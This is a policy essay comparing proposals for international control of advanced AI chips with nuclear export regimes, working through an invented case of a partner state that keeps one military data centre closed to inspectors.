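The United States can grant or withdraw access to most of the world's advanced AI chips without asking another government. Several groups of researchers have proposed international arrangements instead, borrowing heavily from nuclear control. They describe in detail how to count and track chips but hardly discuss what suppliers should do when a valued partner refuses the conditions.

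### Four plans and a declaration

Belfield's proposal is the closest to the nuclear model. His Secure Chips Agreement would do for chips what Article III of the NPT does for nuclear material. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that did not comply with the safeguards of a new International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA. The agreement would not affect ordinary electronics, since the chips it covers are less than 1% of all high-end chips.

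*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that could stop dangerous training runs by cutting off the computing power they need. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends that governments treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, mainly to keep the chips from terrorists and small pariah states.

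The strictest plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work on AI far more capable than people. The United States and China would lead a ban on training runs above 10^24 calculations, about a quarter of what it took to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Nobody would be allowed to keep chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s outside a monitored facility.

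Governments have agreed on something much looser. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine other participants in Pax Silica signed the San Francisco Declaration, printed in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They promised to jointly protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, to cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies" and to set up working groups, including one on AI security.

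| Proposal | Who would belong | What members would owe | Who would decide on access | Favoured states that do not qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement | The main chip-producing states and others that comply; probably not China | Regulate the largest training runs, track chips, accept the agency's safeguards | Participating states, with the agency checking compliance | Refused large quantities until they comply |
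| The pause button of Al Ramiah and colleagues | Left open; a council under the G7, the OECD or the United Nations | Common control lists, buyer classes and quotas | The council sets the classes, national agencies issue licences | Not discussed in the export-control plan |
| The chip controls of Hendrycks and colleagues | No group; the United States starts and encourages China to follow | License and track every advanced chip | National export authorities | Not discussed; companies with good records may get exemptions |
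| The halt proposed by Scher and colleagues | The United States and China, then as many states as possible | Obey training limits, keep chips in monitored facilities | An executive council, at first only the United States and China | No exemption in the outline of the agreement |
| San Francisco Declaration | Ten signatories at the start | Cooperate in protecting technology | Each government under its own rules | The announcement mentions no entry test |

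The Secure Chips Agreement would tie the right to buy chips to membership in the regime, whereas the Nuclear Suppliers Group keeps trade and membership separate. Belfield does not say how members would vote. If each member had a veto, suppliers could not sell to a partner without also giving it a veto over later applicants.

Scher and colleagues, who address voting more directly, want few parties to have a say in changing the agreement so that it can adapt quickly. They would add to the council only states with significant power or leverage over AI development. This would avoid the 48 vetoes of the Nuclear Suppliers Group but keep the two most important, those of the United States and China. If each founder had to agree to an exemption, an American partner would need China's consent and would probably have to wait until China had a partner of its own to propose, much as India has waited for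 membership.

The other two plans leave more room for favouritism than they appear to. Al Ramiah and colleagues would let only "trusted actors" buy powerful chips but don't define trust, so a council could put a friendly state in the best class without calling it an exemption. Their chapter on the NPT uses North Korea as its hard case and does not discuss India. Hendrycks and colleagues would exempt buyers with a strong record of compliance if they reported every resale or relocation of a chip. They have companies in mind, but a government could easily extend the idea to a whole country.

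The San Francisco Declaration began as an agreement among partners rather than suppliers. Its first signatories included Qatar and the UAE but not Taiwan or the Netherlands, two of the five places that Belfield identifies as controlling the main steps of chip production. The Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

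The United States has also considered a test of loyalty. In August, *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on a draft American letter to 35 governments that had signed Pax Silica or a related statement. The letter warned them that they could not also join China's rival AI framework. Such a condition would bring the coalition closer to the kind of club Davis describes, because it would test whose side a government was on and reveal little about how well it guarded its chips. China responded to the declaration by objecting to closed, exclusive groupings (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026).

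In June the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called for a coalition led by the United States to set AI rules and standards, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). Their companies have a commercial interest in which countries the coalition would let them serve.

### How chips differ from nuclear goods

The United States can usually act alone on chips, unlike on reactors, so it can quickly grant a state an exemption or withdraw one. If it handed the decision to a group that worked by consensus, an exemption would take longer to obtain, and a single member friendly to the favoured state could block any attempt to withdraw it.

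Washington still has a reason to share the decision, because it cannot police every component alone. WireScreen, which sells supply-chain data, cites an analysis that traces banned Samsung memory into China through a distributor and a packaging firm. South Korea can monitor a South Korean manufacturer more easily than the United States can, and it may want a say over the rules in return.

Favouring some states also does less diplomatic damage while no treaty defines who may own AI chips. The India waiver offended governments that had given up nuclear weapons in return for access to civil nuclear technology. No country has made a comparable promise about AI, so selling chips to a friendly state doesn't violate any such agreement.

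That would change if states signed something like the Secure Chips Agreement. Every government that had opened its data centres to inspectors could then make the complaint New Zealand made in 2008. Countries that suppliers had favoured before the agreement would also expect to keep their existing contracts. Suppliers that hope to write common rules for chips could avoid a dispute like the one over China's old agreement with Pakistan by recording now how many chips each deal covers and when it ends.

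Chips lose their value much faster than reactors, which makes a favour easier to reverse. Belfield argues that states cannot usefully stockpile chips, because new generations overtake the old within years or even months. Suppose a new generation arrives every two years and each chip does twice the work of the last. Four years after losing its supply, a country would be using chips a quarter as powerful as its competitors' newest ones. A reactor would still produce as much electricity as before, and India has been able to store several years of fuel for its reactors.

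A country can still reduce the effect of a cutoff by stockpiling. *The H20 Problem*, from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, reports that the Chinese company Huawei stockpiled restricted chip components before controls took effect. A larger difficulty is that training a model takes only months, and the country keeps the model after its chip supply stops. A cutoff will therefore hurt a country's AI industry over time but may come too late to prevent a particular dangerous system.

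Remote use makes favoured access to chips easier to reverse but riskier to grant. A supplier can let a partner use chips in a data centre elsewhere and end that access the same day. But a partner with its own data centre can rent it to a banned customer without moving any chips, whereas a country that passes on reactor fuel has to ship it, and inspectors can notice that it is missing from the inventory.

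Countries that depend on remote access know they can easily lose it. Woodward and Rogoyski advise them to negotiate guarantees, pool computing power with neighbours and keep open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as a reserve. They cite British and American government tests of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, on a simulated attack against a company network. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. A country that lost the American models would have a weaker substitute that was still usable for many purposes. The more often a supplier cuts off access, the more its partners will invest in such substitutes.

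The comparison with nuclear controls is weakest on inspection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 technical methods for controlling chips and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least developed. Meters inside chips that count calculations would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Cloud companies' billing records are usable now. Software can also recognise AI training from power and network use with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

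These gaps make favouritism easier to defend, because a supplier can argue that inspectors could not have learned much from the part a partner refuses to open. They also make it more dangerous and harder to reverse, because a partner could break its promises without leaving the evidence needed to withdraw the favour. India could divide its nuclear programme by building because inspectors can follow fuel into and out of a reactor, but inspectors cannot tell what chips are used for from the building they are in, since the same chips can run hospital software and design weapons on the same day.

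### Should suppliers favour aligned states?

The argument for favouring aligned states is stronger for chips than it was for reactors. American officials worry most that chips will reach China. A government that sees China as a threat has its own reasons to prevent this, so its alignment helps predict what it will do with the chips. Nuclear suppliers, by contrast, could infer little from India's wariness of China about whether India would test another weapon.

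Favouring a partner is also quicker than agreeing on general criteria. The Nuclear Suppliers Group took seven years to agree on criteria for enrichment and reprocessing sales, and it has never agreed on criteria for admitting states outside the NPT. Several generations of chips would be replaced in seven years, and the buyer might have found another supplier.

Selling to a partner also gives the supplier influence. G42 promised to remove its Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested in it, and India put eight more reactors under safeguards as part of its deal with the United States. A country that suppliers turn away has no reason to make such concessions. If it buys from a rival, its engineers will learn to write software for the rival's chips, which will make the country hard to win back.

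Opponents of special treatment can reply that the rival supplier, Huawei, is still small. WireScreen cites a Council on Foreign Relations assessment that Huawei's total AI computing power will be about 2% of Nvidia's over 2025–2027. On that figure, most countries that want a very large data centre cannot get an equivalent one from Huawei, so American negotiators can insist on inspections without losing many customers. Ansari expects chip manufacturing to become less concentrated, which means suppliers have more power to set conditions now than they will later.

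Political alignment can also change much faster than a data centre can, as India's relations with Washington did between 2025 and 2026. And a friendly government can lose control of an AI system, or let thieves copy it, as easily as an unfriendly one with equally poor security.

Special treatment also affects the countries that do not get it. Harithas suggests that they might form a bloc, rather than seek promotion or turn to China as observers usually expect. Its members could bargain with both suppliers and agree to refuse inspections from either.

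Both arguments have force, and which is stronger depends mostly on how good the buyer's alternatives are. If a rival can supply equivalent chips within a year, a supplier that refuses a partner may achieve nothing and lose influence. If the wait is much longer, as it probably is today for the largest projects, suppliers gain little by giving up inspections to close a sale quickly. Suppliers could still reasonably use a buyer's alignment to decide whom to supply first, or how thoroughly to check against resale to China.

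### An invented case: one closed data centre

Suppose ten governments form a chip suppliers' group that works by consensus. Its main rule is that a buyer must open all its large data centres to inspectors. A country that the leading supplier wants as a partner asks for 100,000 advanced chips for a civilian data centre. It will open the new centre, but not an existing government site where it uses 12,000 similar chips for civilian work and 8,000 for military AI. The country's regional rival also wants chips, and a competing supplier outside the group is ready to sell to either country.

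The new centre would let the applicant move its civilian work out of the closed site and use all 20,000 of that site's chips for military purposes. The applicant would increase its military computing power two and a half times without diverting any imported chips, and inspectors at the new centre would find nothing wrong. Imported uranium freed India's own uranium for military use in the same way.

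Suppliers could reduce this effect, though not remove it, by requiring the closed site to stay at its present size. They could estimate that size from outside, using the site's electricity use and heat output. Ansari considers such coarse monitoring possible today. A government planning a large military programme would give up much more by accepting the limit than one content with 20,000 chips, so a government's response would also give suppliers some evidence of its intentions.

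#### Refusal

If the group refuses, the applicant can open the closed site to inspection, do without the chips or buy from the competing supplier. If that supplier can deliver the equivalent of 15,000 chips a year, the applicant would wait almost seven years for its 100,000 and might accept inspection instead. If the supplier can deliver 60,000 a year, the wait falls to 20 months, and the group loses the sale and any chance of inspecting either site.

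The rival would welcome the refusal, though it would have no precedent to cite if it later asked for special terms of its own. The smaller members would also be content, since they would keep a rule that treats everyone alike and most would lose few sales. The leading supplier would lose the most, so it might keep pressing for an exemption or threaten to sell outside the group.

#### An exemption for one state

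An exemption gets the applicant its chips soonest but leaves it no further reason to open the closed site. The rival then asks for the same terms, and if the group refuses, the competing supplier can sell to the rival and point out that the group has already broken its own rule. The India waiver weakened American objections to China's reactor sales in the same way.

The smaller members would have to decide how long to hold out. To avoid giving way one by one, as the objectors did in Vienna, they could agree in advance on the one condition they would not drop, such as the limit on the closed site, and insist that the text include it.

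The exemption could also have an expiry date, which India's lacks. If it ran out after two years unless every member agreed to renew it, the applicant would have to keep the smaller members satisfied.

#### Criteria open to all

The group could instead let any country keep one military site closed if it limited the site's size, opened all its other large data centres and had no serious record of passing chips on. The applicant would probably qualify, but would have to wait while the members argued over the wording. It might also resent a rule that treated it the same as its rival.

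The rival would have a reason to improve its export controls, because it could see what it would gain. But if it had a poor record, it would say the members had written the criteria to exclude it. A competing supplier could still offer chips with no conditions, but could no longer claim that the group served only its friends. If that supplier joined the group, it could delay agreement on the criteria until they suited its own client, as China has done over Indian membership.

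Smaller members would probably like this answer best on grounds of fairness, but unlike a single exemption, it would let every existing member close a site too. If all ten did, the group would have eleven closed sites, counting the applicant's, instead of one. General criteria therefore make sense only if the group could tolerate every qualifying country using the exemption.

#### Staged access with automatic suspension

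The group could also deliver the chips in four batches of 25,000, six months apart. Before each delivery, inspectors would count the chips already in the new centre, check its customer records and estimate the size of the closed site. If they were refused entry, found chips missing or found that the limit had been exceeded, deliveries would stop at once. Members could restart them only by consensus, so any one member could block a restart, which is the reverse of the position under the India waiver.

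American officials have considered something similar. *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, describes a draft rule that would have set stricter conditions for larger orders. Buyers of small installations could have avoided a licence if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software that stopped them from being linked into large clusters. Foreign companies that wanted up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances from their governments, and installations of up to 200,000 could have required visits by American officials. For larger orders, the United States might have demanded security guarantees or investment in American data centres.

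Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, thought the draft could help prevent diversion to China, but he worried that its worldwide reach showed an intent to use chips as leverage over allies. A demand for investment has little to do with security, and it would make the scheme worse at testing buyers' intentions, since a rich buyer planning misuse could invest as readily as an honest one. The draft never became a rule, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai.

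In the invented case, the applicant would object that it could not plan a national data centre around a supply that might stop every six months. It would probably ask for spare chips or guaranteed deliveries, as India asked for a fuel reserve, but any large reserve would weaken the threat of suspension. The competing supplier would advertise its own chips as more dependable. The rival would try to provoke a suspension with accusations. The group would therefore have to rely on its inspectors' findings about a short list of events and ignore complaints from other governments.

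The smaller members would gain the most from this arrangement, because any one of them could prevent deliveries from restarting after a violation. The leading supplier would lose its freedom to overlook a violation for diplomatic reasons. It might insist on a power to override the suspension, like the one American law gives the president over nuclear trade after an Indian test. The more valuable the applicant was as a partner, the less reason it would then have to fear a suspension.

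Staging also gives the group less leverage as deliveries proceed. After the second batch the group can still withhold 50,000 chips, but after the fourth it can withhold only repairs and the next generation. Hendrycks and colleagues propose chips that stop working unless the supplier regularly renews their authorisation, which would let the group suspend all 100,000 at any time. The applicant would then have to give foreigners the power to shut off chips its hospitals and banks depend on, and it might prefer slower chips from the competing supplier.

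A partial suspension would be easier to accept. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe chips that need separate permission to train models or to connect in larger numbers. After a violation, these chips could keep running existing services but could not train large new models. Ansari's estimates suggest that secure controls built into chips are still years from wide use, so for now the group would have to rely on holding back deliveries. It could keep more leverage by making each batch larger than the one before. If it delivered 100,000 chips in batches of 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000, it could still withhold 70,000 after the second batch, compared with 50,000 if the four batches were equal.
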